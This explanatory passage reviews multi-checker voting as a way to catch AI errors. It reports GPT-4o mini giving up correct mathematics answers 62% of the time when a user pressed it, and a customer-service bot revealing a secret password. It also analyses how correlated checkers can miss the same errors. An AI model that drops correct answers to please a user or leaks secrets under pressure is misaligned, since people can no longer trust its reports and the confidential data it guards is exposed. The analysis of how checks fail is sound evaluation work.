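In one test, GPT-4o mini gave a wrong answer 62% of the time when a user pressed it to change its correct answer to a mathematics problem. A single checker approved 21% of the wrong answers and 73% of the right ones. Using six checkers reduced the share of accepted answers that were wrong to 15.6%, but cost about 6.6 times as much as a single unchecked answer. The paper says four approvals were required, but its formula and the share of answers accepted both fit a threshold of three. In a second test, the method reduced how often a customer-service bot revealed a secret password from 22% to 3.2%.

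The simplest calculation assumes that all bad answers are equally likely to be approved and that votes are independent. Under these assumptions, the failure rate in the mathematics task could fall to one in a trillion at 50 times the original cost. Watts and Sokol also give a more cautious estimate of 109 times the original cost, which allows approval rates to differ between answers. They prove that the failure rate falls exponentially as cost rises if the answer that checkers approve most often is safe, but they acknowledge that nobody can be sure of this when the number of possible answers is huge.

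A sample of 100 answers can't establish it. If one answer in a thousand contained an error that the checkers approved 95% of the time, and they approved good answers less often, at least 0.26% of accepted answers would be wrong no matter how many checkers voted. A very strict threshold would raise that share, because it would reject mostly good answers. The checkers in the mathematics test could also work out the answer themselves, whereas checkers with only a summary would have little basis for voting on what the lost history contained.

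Repeated checks can miss the same errors, as the three checks in Singh and Pawar's pipeline did. If each had missed errors independently at the published rates, 10.6% of the errors would have escaped all three, but 23.1% did. The first check caught 75.4% of errors. The other two together added only 1.5 percentage points, because they applied the same method to text derived from the same figures and mostly flagged errors the first had already found. A different kind of check, such as recalculating the totals or having a person compare a sample with the filings, would probably have caught more of the remaining errors than a third copy of the same program.
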